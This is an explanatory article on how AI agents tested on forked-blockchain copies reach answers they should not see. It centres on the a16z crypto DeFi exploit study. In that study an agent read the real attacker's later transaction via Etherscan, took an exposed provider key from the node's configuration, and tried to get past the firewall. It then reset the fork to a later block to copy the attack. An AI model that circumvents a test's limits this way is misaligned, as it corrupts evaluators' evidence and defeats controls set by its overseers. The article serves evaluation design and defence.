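# AI agents that get round the limits of their tests, and the case of the reset blockchain fork

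## What is a forked blockchain, and why are AI agents tested on one?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line. Researchers measure what agents can do by setting them tasks inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. In 2026 several groups reported agents that had got round such limits. One report came from two engineers at a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Park and Gleason, in *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, described an agent whose task was to work out an attack on a financial program, and which instead moved its private copy of the Ethereum blockchain forward to a point where the real attack was already on record. (DeFi is short for decentralised finance, meaning financial services that run as programs on a blockchain.)

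That private copy was a forked blockchain, or forked chain. It reproduces a real blockchain from a chosen point in its history, and anyone can try out transactions on it without affecting the original. Software developers built the tools for making these copies to test their own programs, which explains much about what the tools do and don't guard against.

### A ledger that keeps its thefts

*Technical intro to Ethereum*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, defines a blockchain as a public database that many computers share and update together. A transaction is a request to change the database, and the simplest kind is a payment from one account to another. The network groups transactions into blocks of dozens or hundreds, and according to *Blocks*, another page of the documentation, Ethereum adds a new block every twelve seconds. The blocks have a strict order, as do the transactions inside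 each block, and every transaction starts from the balances and other data left by the one before it. "The state of Ethereum at block 1,000" therefore has an exact meaning, which is every balance and stored value once the last transaction in that block has run.

Each block also carries a hash of the block before it, a short string of characters computed from that block's contents. If somebody altered an old payment, the hash would no longer match, every later block would fail in turn, and everyone running the software would notice. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the result an append-only ledger. Users correct an old entry by adding a new one, and the old one stays. Anybody can read the whole ledger on a chain like Ethereum, which people can use without permission.

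Besides payments, the ledger holds programs called smart contracts, which developers upload and any user can run for a fee. *Technical intro to Ethereum* compares a smart contract to a vending machine, since it carries out its action when someone supplies the right input and certain conditions hold. Exchanges and lending services run on smart contracts, and some hold a great deal of money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who tested AI agents on smart contracts in a research project with the AI company Anthropic, point out that software handles every trade and loan without human involvement, so a flaw in the program can allow direct theft.

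A theft of this kind consists of one or more transactions, which are recorded in a block. They stay there even if the thief gives the money back, because the repayment is recorded as a separate transaction. The record is unusually complete for a crime, showing which account called which contract, with what inputs, and in what order. It is also easy to find. Chen, Kemper and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Replicating Historical Exploits on EVM-Compatible Blockchains*, identified attackers' contracts by their labels on Etherscan, a website for browsing Ethereum's records. These labels attribute the contracts to a particular exploiter.

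Volunteers have also rewritten past attacks as scripts that anyone can run. Chen and colleagues counted 539 attack contracts in the best-known collection, DeFiHackLabs, in late 2024. *DeFi Hack Labs*, a directory entry from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists a contribution as recent as May 2026. New attacks continue to provide material for more scripts. DefiLlama, a public tracker, counted 372 incidents and $8.8 billion in losses in 2026 up to November 28, though a single theft from the exchange Binance made up $6.36 billion of that, and the list includes stolen passwords and keys as well as flawed contracts.

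Many of the most costly attacks on contracts use price manipulation, the type of attack that Park and Gleason chose for their test. A contract that lends money against collateral has to get the collateral's price from somewhere, and the OWASP entry *SC03:2026* uses the term for any case where an attacker can influence that price, directly or indirectly. The contract then uses a false price and pays out more than it should.

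### How programs read the chain

A program that uses Ethereum has to go through a node, which is a program that holds or fetches blockchain data and answers requests about it. *JSON-RPC API* specifies the names and formats of these requests, so software written for one node works with another. RPC stands for remote procedure call, the general term for asking a program elsewhere to do something and return the result. One request returns an account's balance, for example, and another returns the contents of a block. Many requests take a block number, so a program can request an account's balance as of today or as of a day three years ago.

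Most nodes cannot readily look up old state. According to *Nodes and clients*, a standard full node keeps detailed state for only about the latest 128 blocks, which at twelve seconds a block covers less than half an hour. It has to recompute anything older. Archive nodes delete nothing and can look up a balance from years back, but they need terabytes of storage. Developers who want old data therefore tend to rent access from a company that runs archive nodes. *Forking other networks*, a guide from Hardhat (a set of tools for writing and testing smart contracts), recommends Infura and Alchemy. The customer gets a web address to send requests to and a personal access key. In a forked chain, this outside service is called the upstream provider.

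### Making the copy

To fork a blockchain for a test, a developer starts a development node on their own machine and sets it to behave like the real chain at a certain block. This affects nobody else, unlike a fork in the older sense used by Yaga and colleagues, which is a change to a blockchain's technology that affects everyone on the network. The a16z crypto test used Anvil, which Foundry's *Anvil* describes as a fast local node that runs entirely in a computer's memory. Foundry, like Hardhat, is a toolkit for Ethereum developers.

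The copy is nearly empty at the start. Hardhat's *Simulated Networks by EDR* explains that the simulated chain loads data from the remote one only when something requests it, so the developer does not have to download the whole history. Suppose a test program requests an account's balance. If the development node does not already have the figure, it requests the balance as of the starting block from the upstream provider, stores it, and returns it to the program. If the program then sends a transaction that spends half the money, the node changes its stored figure and uses that one from then on, without sending the transaction to the provider. Documentation from Chainstack, another company that rents out nodes, confirms that such transactions update only the local state.

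By default, Hardhat's node forks from a recent block. Hardhat recommends fixing the block number instead, which it calls pinning, for two reasons. Without pinning, the chain's state can change between runs, so a test may pass one day and fail the next even if the program is the same. Pinning also lets the node reuse data it fetched earlier, which made tests up to twenty times faster in Hardhat's measurements.

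Neither reason involves keeping the later blocks secret, since developers testing their own software have no one to hide them from. The pinned block sets where the copy begins, and the upstream provider still has all the blocks that came after it.

Development nodes also accept administrative requests, which change the simulated chain directly and which an ordinary node would refuse. Developers need these requests for testing. Someone testing a savings contract that pays interest after a year, for example, can move the chain's clock forward instead of waiting. They may also want an account with a million in it, or want to act as an account whose private key belongs to somebody else. Devcon's *Cheatcalls EIP* (2024), the summary of a talk at a conference for Ethereum developers, says that each development node has a slightly different set of these requests, which wastes programmers' time.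 Restarting the fork from another block is a routine administrative request. Hardhat documents it as a convenience and lets the developer change the upstream provider in the same step.

Who can send such requests depends on the tool. Anvil accepts them alongside the standard ones, according to Foundry's *RPC method reference*, so a program that can read a balance can by default also rewrite it. Tenderly, a competing service, accepts them only through a separate administrative address. viem's *Set Up Anvil and Fork*, a guide for users of that programming library, tells developers never to expose an Anvil node to an untrusted network, since test requests can overwrite balances, code and the state of the chain. That advice protects against strangers on a network but assumes that the program using the node locally is the developer's own, which is no longer true when an evaluator has an AI agent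 use the node instead.

### A worked example

An agent under test works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs the test and records what happens. The harness usually places the agent in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. A firewall, a set of rules about what network traffic may pass, stops software in the container from contacting anything outside it. The container and firewall together make up a typical sandbox. In the harness that Xiao and colleagues built, the forked node runs inside the container with the agent, which gets the target contract's source code, a command line and a file editor.

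In a hypothetical example, a lending contract holds 500 ether (Ethereum's currency) at the end of block 1,000, and a thief takes 480 of it in block 1,001. To test whether an agent could have found the flaw the thief used, an evaluator pins the fork at block 1,000 and gives the agent an account with 10 ether.

The agent queries the node for the contract's balance and gets 500. It may read the contract's code and any earlier transaction, back to the first block, because a real attacker could have done that too. It then writes a proof of concept, a working script that shows the flaw can be exploited. The harness runs the script on the fork, which adds its own block, also numbered 1,001, to hold the new transactions. If the agent's account now contains 300 ether, the attack worked.

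So there are two blocks numbered 1,001, with the same parent and different contents. The one on the fork contains whatever the agent did. The real one contains the thief's transaction with all its inputs, and an agent that could read it would have a worked solution in front of it. Real records from after the pinned block are future data. (They are in the future only from the fork's point of view. The theft itself may be years old.)

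The agent should have everything up to the end of block 1,000 and nothing from the real block 1,001 onward. Hiding one transaction would not be enough. If the agent could look up only the contract's balance at the real block 1,002, it would see 20 and know that the contract had lost nearly everything within two blocks. That is a strong hint that the flaw is real and worth a longer search.

The fork makes such a strict separation difficult. A node that loads data as needed has to reach its upstream provider. The firewall can block the agent from contacting the provider, but it must let the node do so, and the agent can send requests to the node. Unless somebody has loaded all the necessary data beforehand, the sandbox has a connection to a service that holds the answer.

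### Why evaluators use past attacks anyway

An evaluator could avoid the problem by inventing flawed contracts, but invented flaws may not resemble real ones, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent could break contracts that hold real money. Contracts in current use are realistic, but when an agent fails to break one, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent was weak or the contract was sound. If the agent succeeds, people's money is at risk until the contract's owner repairs the flaw.

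A past theft has neither drawback. The contract was real, it held real funds, and at least one person took them, so an agent that fails to take any has missed a working attack. Nobody loses anything when the attack runs again on a fork, which is why Xiao and colleagues ran their agents' exploits only in simulators. Scoring is also simple, since the harness runs the script and checks the balance, and no expert has to judge a written account of possible flaws in the code. Chen and colleagues, who were studying defences rather than AI, describe forking the block where a hack occurred as the usual way to study it.

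The drawback of this setup is that the answer already exists. The attack is permanently recorded in the ledger, Etherscan may have labelled it, and volunteers have written working scripts for hundreds of such attacks. The scoring method adds to the problem, because a balance shows that an attack worked but not how the agent found it. In the example above, an agent that worked out a profitable script from the contract's code and an agent that copied the thief's transaction would both end with far more than the 10 ether they started with, and the harness would count both as successes.

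## What happened in the a16z crypto experiment?

Park and Gleason wanted to know how far a person with no expertise could get by having an ordinary AI agent attack a DeFi contract. They published their account on April 28, 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Agent Bypasses Sandbox Controls in a16z DeFi Study*. They already thought agents were good at spotting flaws in code, but they were less sure that an agent could turn a flaw into a script that makes money. They chose price manipulation because flaws of that kind are unusually hard to turn into a profitable script.

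For example, suppose a lending contract reads the price of ether from a trading pool that holds 100 ether and $200,000 in a dollar-backed token, a ratio of $2,000 per ether. Somebody then buys half the ether. Under a common pricing formula, which keeps the product of the two holdings constant, the buyer pays $200,000 and leaves the pool with 50 ether and $400,000. The ratio is now $8,000, so for the moment the lending contract values ether offered as collateral at four times the earlier price. The buyer doesn't need to have $200,000, because some DeFi services offer flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within a single transaction.

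Once the attacker has seen that the price can be moved, making a profit still requires borrowing more against the inflated collateral than the whole manoeuvre costs, and repaying the flash loan before the transaction ends. Park and Gleason contrast this with access-control flaws, where a contract lets outsiders use a function that should be restricted, and getting from the flaw to the theft takes fairly few steps.

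### The set-up

The researchers took their test cases from the Ethereum incidents that DeFiHackLabs, a volunteer-run collection of past attacks, lists as price manipulation. They removed a few miscategorized incidents, leaving 20. They chose Ethereum because many of its projects hold large sums and it has a complicated history of attacks. They tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4 with no custom additions.

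Park and Gleason gave the agent the address of the target contract, the relevant block number, Foundry's developer tools and a forked chain running on Anvil. They also gave it access to Etherscan's data service so it could fetch contracts' source code. They did not tell it how the flaw worked, how to exploit it, or which contracts the attack involved.

The agent did know from the start that the contract had a flaw, and what kind. The one sentence quoted from its instructions tells it to find "the price manipulation vulnerability in this contract" and write a proof of concept for it. Someone looking through live contracts for a target would not have that information.

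Park and Gleason ran each finished script on a fork and counted it as a success if it made more than $100, a threshold they deliberately set low.

### Ten successes, then two

On the first run, the agent produced a profitable script for 10 of the 20 cases. Before they looked at how it had done so, Park and Gleason found this impressive and "a little unsettling", because the agent seemed to be reading unfamiliar code, finding the flaw and building the attack with no help.

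The agent had been given access to Etherscan to look up source code, but Etherscan also lists transactions, including those after the target block. The agent requested that list and found the real attacker's transaction. It studied the transaction's inputs and its execution trace, a step-by-step record of what the transaction did, and used them as a reference for its own script. This is answer leakage, meaning that the agent could reach the solution during the test. The leak came entirely through Etherscan, which is separate from the forked chain and was not limited to data up to the pinned block.

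Park and Gleason don't break down the ten successes, so the agent may have managed some of them without Etherscan. The ten failures are also a little puzzling, because the agent had the same access in those cases. Either it never looked up the attack, or it did and still couldn't build a working script.

They then built a sealed environment. Etherscan now returned only a contract's source code and its ABI, a list of the contract's functions and the inputs each one takes. A local node pinned to a fixed block supplied the blockchain data, and a firewall blocked all outside network access. In this environment the agent succeeded in 2 of 20 cases, or 10%, which Park and Gleason took as their baseline. That figure is rough, because with so few cases each success changes the rate by five percentage points.

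Even those two successes may not have come from reasoning alone. A sealed sandbox stops an agent from looking things up, but the model may still remember material from its training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *CyberChainBench*, a larger test built from the same volunteer collection, that leading models may have seen the collection's scripts, or written accounts of the attacks, before any test began. Dates would help to rule out this problem, called training contamination, but Park and Gleason give none for their 20 incidents.

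The same paper reports that Codex with GPT-5.4, the pairing that Park and Gleason used, scored 43.3% at writing exploits. That figure and the 10% come from different tasks, so I would not read either as a correction of the other. Huang and colleagues told the agent which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was, and they gave partial credit according to how much of the real attacker's profit the script recovered. Price manipulation made up only 23% of their full collection. They rated 42% of that collection as easy, meaning that the exploit takes a single step and somebody could write it in under half an hour.

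### Guidance written from the answers

Park and Gleason next gave the agent written guidance, which they call skills, to see how far knowledge alone could improve its performance. They had an AI system analyse each of the 20 incidents and record the root cause, attack path and main mechanisms. They then drew up a catalogue of flaw patterns from these analyses. They also added templates for several kinds of attack and a procedure that ran from fetching the source code to testing the finished script.

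One pattern in the catalogue is the vault donation. A vault is a contract that holds a pool of tokens and issues shares in it. Some vaults price each share by dividing the number of tokens they hold by the number of shares. If a vault holds 1,000 tokens and has issued 1,000 shares, each share is worth one token. Anyone who donates another 1,000 tokens to the vault doubles the share price, and a lender that accepts the shares as collateral will then lend twice as much against them.

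Park and Gleason kept the patterns general so that the guidance would not restate each case, but it still covered every type of flaw in the test. They meant it to show the most that knowledge could help an agent. They reasoned that if an agent with this much help still fell short of 20, something other than a lack of knowledge must be holding it back.

The guided agent succeeded in 14 cases, a large gain over 2. But this is weak evidence of how it would do on contracts outside the set, because the guidance came from the same incidents the agent had to reproduce. Park and Gleason acknowledge this and say that more experiments would be needed to test whether the skills carry over to other contracts.

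### Where the agent got stuck

According to Park and Gleason, the agent identified the core flaw in every case where it failed. It went wrong afterwards, while assembling the attack or judging whether the attack would be profitable.

In one case, the real attacker had inflated the value of some collateral with a donation, then drained several lending markets by borrowing repeatedly through two cooperating contracts. The agent worked out most of this, including where to get the flash loan and how to raise the price. But it compared the cost of the donation with what it could borrow from each market separately, and every time it concluded that the attack would lose money. In every run, it missed the repeated borrowing that made the real attack profitable.

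Another contract had almost nothing to lend except the collateral. The agent looked for other assets to take, found few or none, and declared the attack unworkable, but the real attacker had borrowed the collateral back. In other runs, the agent tried to shift the price with large trades. The contract used a pricing method that dampens the effect of trades, and in some of those runs the agent decided that the price was safe from manipulation. The real attacker had moved the price another way, without relying on trades.

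The agent came closest to succeeding in a case where it had the right plan but dropped it. The contract cancelled any transaction that pushed its pool more than about 2% out of balance. In every run, the agent found this limit and calculated what it could earn within it. It judged the earnings too small and gave up, although the real attacker had made a profit under the same limit.

Park and Gleason found that their scoring rule encouraged the agent to give up early. They first set the threshold for success at $10,000. Even where the real theft had exceeded $1 million, the agent would make a rough estimate, decide that $10,000 was out of reach and stop searching. When they lowered the threshold to $100, the agent pursued the same strategies for longer and succeeded more often. They do not say how much more often, or whether they had already lowered the threshold when they ran the first test.

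Park and Gleason conclude that finding a flaw and building an exploit are different abilities, and that the difficulty of multi-step attacks limits the agent more than lack of knowledge does. The failures fit that reading, but the effect of lowering the profit target complicates it. An agent that succeeds when asked for less money already had the necessary skill but had misjudged the payoff. The researchers accept that some failures came from such misjudgments, and leave open whether better prompts or a better harness would fix the rest.

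Park and Gleason claim that the agent always found the flaw, but the prompt had already named the type of flaw. The claim also comes straight after the result for the guided agent, whose instructions described every pattern in the set, so it may refer only to that agent. Miller (2026), in *A16z Crypto Research Highlights AI's Role in Decentralized Finance Security*, says the unguided agent found the flaw in all 20 cases, which Park and Gleason do not state. When Huang and colleagues gave Codex with GPT-5.4 neither the type of flaw nor the function that contained it, the agent named both correctly in 32.5% of cases.

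### The reset

The episode that drew the press happened while Park and Gleason were testing the sealed environment. In one case nobody had published the target contract's source code, so the agent couldn't get it from Etherscan, the only outside source still open to it. The agent had to work from bytecode, the low-level instructions that the blockchain runs. Such contracts are fairly common, and 116 of the 541 cases in the collection that Huang and colleagues assembled had only bytecode. The agent was making little progress with it.

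The agent then requested the local node's configuration. Foundry lists this among Anvil's routine requests, and the reply includes details of the fork. In this case, those details included the URL of the upstream provider, Alchemy, which contained Park and Gleason's access key in plain text.

The agent tried to connect to that address directly, but the firewall blocked it. So far the sandbox had worked as its builders intended, apart from the exposed key.

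Next the agent told the node to reset itself to a later block. The firewall did not block this request, because it went only to the local node. The node restarted from the later block, so its history now included the real attack. The agent may have had a good idea of where to look for the attack, since it had the relevant block number and a test of this kind normally starts just before the theft.

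The agent used the same local node to search the logs and transactions of the later blocks. It found the attack and retrieved its execution trace. After studying the trace, it set the node back to the original block and wrote a script that worked.

Setting the node back had a practical use. At the later block the attack had already happened and the contract's funds might well be gone, so the agent needed the earlier state to build and test its own attack. The reset could also look like an attempt to hide what had happened. Park and Gleason don't report which consideration, if either, appeared in the agent's reasoning.

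### The fix, and a mistake about the key

After finding this, Park and Gleason placed a program called a proxy between the agent and the node to filter the agent's requests. The proxy used an allow-list, which means it refused every request not on a list of permitted ones. The list included only standard Ethereum requests, such as those for balances and blocks, so the proxy blocked Anvil's own administrative and debugging requests. An allow-list suits a tool like Anvil, whose manual describes dozens of administrative requests, because the evaluator doesn't have to work out in advance which of them could do harm. Park and Gleason do not describe any further test of the sandbox with the proxy in place.

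Some press coverage gives the stolen key a larger role than it had. Miller writes that the agent extracted the key and "leveraged this information to reset the node's state", which enabled it to "predict future blockchain outcomes". But Park and Gleason describe only one use of the key, an attempt at a direct connection, which the firewall blocked. And the agent was reading the record of a theft that had already happened, not predicting one. BeInCrypto gives the steps in the right order, but the summary at the top of its article mentions the key and the reset together, which could lead readers to make the same mistake.

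The agent did not need to supply a key to reset the fork. According to Foundry, a reset request can name a new provider or leave the provider out. If it is left out, the node keeps its current provider and changes only the block. The node had held the key since it started. Park and Gleason do not publish the request, so the agent may have included the address and key anyway, but it did not need to.

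Even if an evaluator had removed the key from the node's reply, the agent could still have reset the chain and moved it forward. Anyone who runs a similar test therefore can't rely on hiding the key to prevent a reset.

### How Park and Gleason read the event

They headed their account "The agent escaped the sandbox", though whether "escape" is the right word depends on what counts as the sandbox's boundary. They were struck that the agent had worked out for itself how to use tools that it was "never explicitly given", and they had not expected it to use the reset to get past the pinned block. They note that this was a small test, but see in it a wider pattern of "tool-enabled agents circumventing constraints to achieve their goals".

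"Never explicitly given" is accurate in that Park and Gleason mention no instruction about the reset. But they had given the agent Foundry's tools and a connection to an Anvil node, which accepts administrative requests by default. The agent discovered that resetting the node, an ordinary convenience for developers, would give it access to the answer.

The researchers also write that test environments built on historical data are more fragile than people might think, and their study supports this well. Their own environment leaked through Etherscan and, after they closed that route, through the node. They advise readers to keep this in mind when looking at the success rates of other DeFi exploit tests.

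### Missing details

Park and Gleason's blog post is about what agents can do to DeFi contracts. It describes the reset in a few paragraphs near the end, among observations they made along the way, and leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the agent's conduct.

The full prompt is the most important omission. The sentence they quote cannot be all of it. The agent gave up on some attacks because it thought $10,000 was out of reach, so it must have learned of that bar from somewhere, and the quoted sentence does not mention it. They also changed the wording during the project. Early on, the agent sometimes refused the task, offering to help find and repair flaws but not to exploit them, and then ended the session. Refusals became much rarer after Park and Gleason described the work as reproducing a vulnerability and explained why they needed it. (They were annoyed by the refusals,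 and remark that a safeguard which yields to rewording is unlikely to stop real misuse.)

Park and Gleason intended Etherscan for source code only and the pinned block as a limit, but they do not report telling the agent either of these things. Without the prompt, nobody outside the project can tell whether they had declared later blocks off limits. The agent broke a rule if it had been told not to look up later transactions, but otherwise it used a service it was given. Park and Gleason call the first run "cheating", which fits better if the agent had been told.

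They publish no transcript, meaning a full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results in a run. The six steps are their own summary, which shows what the agent did and in what order, but not whether it treated the firewall as a prohibition or a technical fault, or whether it considered the pinned block at all.

They also don't report how often this happened. They describe the reset in one case, but don't say how many times the agent attempted that case or whether they searched their other records for similar requests. Phrases such as "in every run" and "in other runs" show that they ran at least some cases repeatedly, yet they give each headline result as a single count out of 20. If a case counted as solved when any one of several attempts worked, 14 out of 20 is a weaker result than it would be with one attempt per case.

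Finally, they do not say how they scored the run with the reset. Its script succeeded, so it would have passed under the $100 rule. They describe the reset as happening while they were building the sandbox, which suggests that they measured the 2 out of 20 after installing the proxy. If the run was instead one of those two successes, the agent solved only one case without the answer, and the baseline falls from 10% to 5%.

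## Did the agent break out of its sandbox?

The agent in the a16z crypto test got hold of records that the sandbox was meant to keep from it, so Park and Gleason had some reason to write that it had escaped. But as far as anyone has reported, it did not get loose on other people's computers, which is what someone who hears of an escape may well picture. The question is hard to answer largely because the word "sandbox" covers several different limits.

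Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note in *AI Sandboxes* that in computer security a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's permissions and its access to resources, while AI researchers also use the word for simulators and supervised trials. They say the shared name gives reviewers little basis for judging the evidence from these environments. The same problem can arise within a single test, where "sandbox" may cover several limits. The a16z sandbox limited where the agent's code could run, which machines the agent could contact, and what information it could see, and any of these limits can fail while the others hold.

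### Where it ran, what it contacted, what it saw

The container limits where the agent's code may run. An agent breaks out of the container if it runs commands or reads files on the host, the computer that runs the container. None of the steps that Park and Gleason list involves the host. The agent sent requests to a node and wrote a script, both of which were part of its job. Without a transcript, nobody outside the project can rule out that it tried something else, but there is no sign that it did.

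The firewall limits which machines the agent may contact. In the only reported test of this limit, the agent tried to connect to the upstream provider and the firewall blocked it. This is direct evidence that the limit held, though one attempt at one address is a weak test.

The agent was not supposed to see anything on the real chain after the pinned block. This limit on information failed completely once the agent reset the node.

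The answer got in even though the firewall held, because the firewall had to let the node reach its provider and its rules covered only who could connect to what. In the earlier example of a theft in block 1,001, requests for the contract's balance at block 1,000 and at block 1,002 would both go from the same node to the same company. A rule about destinations would allow both, though the later balance reveals the theft.

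The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government, has shown in another setting how much an agent can learn despite restricted network access. AISI cut an agent called OpenClaw off from the outside network, except for the internal connections it needed to reach language models, and asked it to learn what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the full name of the person running it, and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. Unlike AISI, Park and Gleason do not report asking their agent to investigate its surroundings.

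The usual vocabulary for sandboxes makes this gap easy to miss. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, AISI's 2025 introduction to its software for testing agents, classifies isolation by tooling (which tools a model may use, and whether it may run code), by host and by network. The host and network categories match the container and the firewall, but no category covers information itself. Tooling comes closest, since one could call the reset request a tool the agent shouldn't have had.

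AISI mainly wanted to stop agents from damaging real systems or reaching sensitive data. A test on a forked chain instead has to keep the agent from looking up a theft that is public knowledge, though only while the test lasts.

Singh and colleagues distinguish between harm that spreads outside a sandbox and corruption of the test apparatus or its evidence. No one has reported that the reset harmed anyone outside the sandbox, but it did corrupt the evidence.

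### A setting and a boundary

The pinned block was a value in the node's configuration, and it worked as a boundary only as long as nobody changed it. The agent could change it through a service it had permission to use. Foundry says Anvil's administrative requests are for "manipulating the node at runtime".

The firewall was also a setting, in the sense that somebody had written its rules and could rewrite them, but the agent had no reported way to do so. A limit is enforced when the party it applies to cannot change it, so whether it is a boundary or a default depends on what that party can do. The pinned block would have been a boundary for an agent that could only read balances and send transactions. This agent could also send administrative requests, so for it the pinned block was only a default.

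Control over the setting would have been useless if the node had had no more access than the agent, because a node with no outside connection can't load a later block that it doesn't already hold.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy if its caller leads it to use authority that the caller lacks on the caller's behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which he tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

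Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. To collect statistics on how people used the programming language, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file. The same directory held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

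Hardy found it hard to say which part was at fault. The code for the debugging output was originally correct and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy concluded that the real problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, but could not indicate which one it was using for a given file.

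In the a16z test, the agent was in the customer's position and the node in the compiler's. The later blocks correspond to the billing file, and the node's connection to the provider corresponds to the compiler's licence. Where the customer supplied a file name, the agent supplied a later block. (Writers on AI also apply Hardy's term to agents themselves, as Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) does in warning of a spread of "confusable deputies". An assistant that has access to its owner's email and follows instructions hidden in a message would be one. Here the agent was the caller.)

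The two cases also went wrong in a similar way. Anvil's reset feature is a convenience for developers, but it became a security hole when Park and Gleason connected the node to a caller that had less access than the node did.

Still, the fit isn't perfect. MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives three conditions for this kind of flaw:

- The intermediary has different access from the caller.
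- Something prevents the caller from making the request to the target directly.
- The caller can make a request that the intermediary does not intend to forward for it.

The node had access that the agent lacked, and the firewall had just blocked the agent's direct attempt. The condition about intention is harder to apply, because Anvil restarted from the block its user chose, as Foundry built it to do. Hardy's compiler needed to keep two authorities separate, whereas Anvil used its own access for any caller that could reach it. "Deputy" therefore fits the node better than "confused" does, since the fault lay in who could send it commands.

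MITRE's closest parallel is a computer chip on which untrusted code cannot read certain secrets directly, but can instruct a component that has access to copy them into memory the code can read. MITRE recommends that the component pass on the identity of whoever started the request, so that the chip can refuse it. That would not have helped in the a16z test, because the provider had no reason to refuse anyone a public block. Only the people running the test knew that the agent should not see it, so the check had to be inside the test.

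Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file could not have given the compiler a token for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities cannot prevent every attack of this type. They define the attack by its effect on data that the attacker has no right to alter, so the agent would not qualify for reading later blocks, although MITRE's chip example is also about reading.

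A broad definition of "confused deputy" could cover most vulnerabilities that involve an active attacker, as MITRE acknowledges, because the vulnerable program usually has access that the attacker wants. Calling the node a deputy therefore explains little unless we also know what the node could reach and who could direct it.

### The Etherscan leak has the same form

Park and Gleason intended the agent to use Etherscan for source code, but in the first run nothing checked whether it was looking up later transactions instead. The node also had a legitimate use but could supply future data, and nothing checked whether the agent's requests to it matched that use.

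Singh and colleagues point to two old security principles that apply to both leaks. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. The agent needed source code from Etherscan and ordinary blockchain data from the node, but it received more from each. Complete mediation means checking every access against the rules, so that permission to make one request does not extend to others.

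Etherscan is a less convincing deputy than the node, however, because the agent only had to request a list of transactions and didn't reconfigure anything. Park and Gleason also describe blocking outside access only after that run, so the run may not have met MITRE's condition that something bars the caller from the target.

In the sealed environment, Park and Gleason put a check on the agent's requests to Etherscan. But until they added the proxy, the node's only protection was a setting that the agent could change.

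### Whether "escape" is the right word

AISI generally uses the word "escape" narrowly. Its *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a test of whether agents can break out of containers. The accompanying paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), counts a run as successful only if the agent reads a file on the host, outside the container. Nothing the a16z agent is known to have done would meet that standard.

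The institute kept to this usage when its own agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that this was "not a case of a model escaping", because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. Whether an agent has escaped depends on the limits its operators set, not on the harm it does, so an agent can do something much worse than read old blocks without escaping.

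That reasoning partly supports Park and Gleason. AISI had granted the access that its agents misused, but Park and Gleason had tried to withhold later blocks. They describe their sandbox as an environment that "cut off access to future information". The agent obtained that information, so it got past the sandbox in the way that mattered most to the experiment. Its attempt to connect to the provider also supports using the word. Although the attempt failed, the agent was trying to reach a machine outside the test's network, whether or not it understood the firewall as a prohibition.

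Saying that the agent broke out of its sandbox is misleading if it suggests that the agent left its container. BeInCrypto opens its article by reporting that the agent "broke out of the sandbox", and many readers will think it left the container, though the article later mentions that the firewall blocked the outside connection. Park and Gleason write more exactly that the agent used the reset to "bypass the pinned fork block", which was the limit that failed.

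Describing the reset as a sandbox escape could affect what an evaluator does next. Someone who thought the agent had broken out of its container would probably want stronger isolation, such as a virtual machine, which imitates a whole separate computer. The reset would also have worked in a virtual machine if the agent could still send the node administrative requests and the node could still reach its provider.

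## How do other smart-contract tests keep the answer out of reach?

The a16z crypto agent found its answer because the local node could fetch later blocks from an outside provider. About ten weeks before Park and Gleason published their account, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released a test that needs no such provider. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), dated February 18, describes the test as a set of tasks in which agents find, repair or exploit flaws in smart contracts.

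### An empty chain

For an exploit task, EVMbench's harness starts a new local chain on Anvil, the development node that Park and Gleason also used, and deploys the flawed contracts on it. The agent then has to drain the contracts' funds. The chain is not a copy of Ethereum, so resetting it would not bring in a theft that someone had already carried out there. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that each task also runs in a container with no internet access.

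Most of the flaws come from auditing competitions, in which independent reviewers race to find problems in a project's code. For many of the tasks, then, the ledger may contain no theft to look up. The answer is in a published audit report instead.

OpenAI also restricted what the agent could request from the node. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, the harness uses a proxy called veto to block requests that only a simulator would accept. Park and Gleason later put a proxy in the same place, so a version of their fix was already public when they described the problem.

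The filter serves a different purpose in EVMbench. The node has no real history behind it, so the main danger is that an agent could use administrative requests to credit its own account with ether and appear to have robbed the contract. The grader provides a second defence by replaying the agent's transactions in a separate container and checking the balances there. Ether that the agent added through an administrative request should not appear in those balances.

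Docs.rs' *veto 0.1.0* documents a proxy of the same name for Anvil and similar nodes. It refuses the requests on a list and forwards all others. The page does not mention EVMbench, but if this is the same program, OpenAI and Paradigm used a block list, whereas Park and Gleason used an allow-list. Forgetting to list a harmful request would probably do less harm in EVMbench than in a16z crypto's test, because EVMbench has no later blocks for the agent to load.

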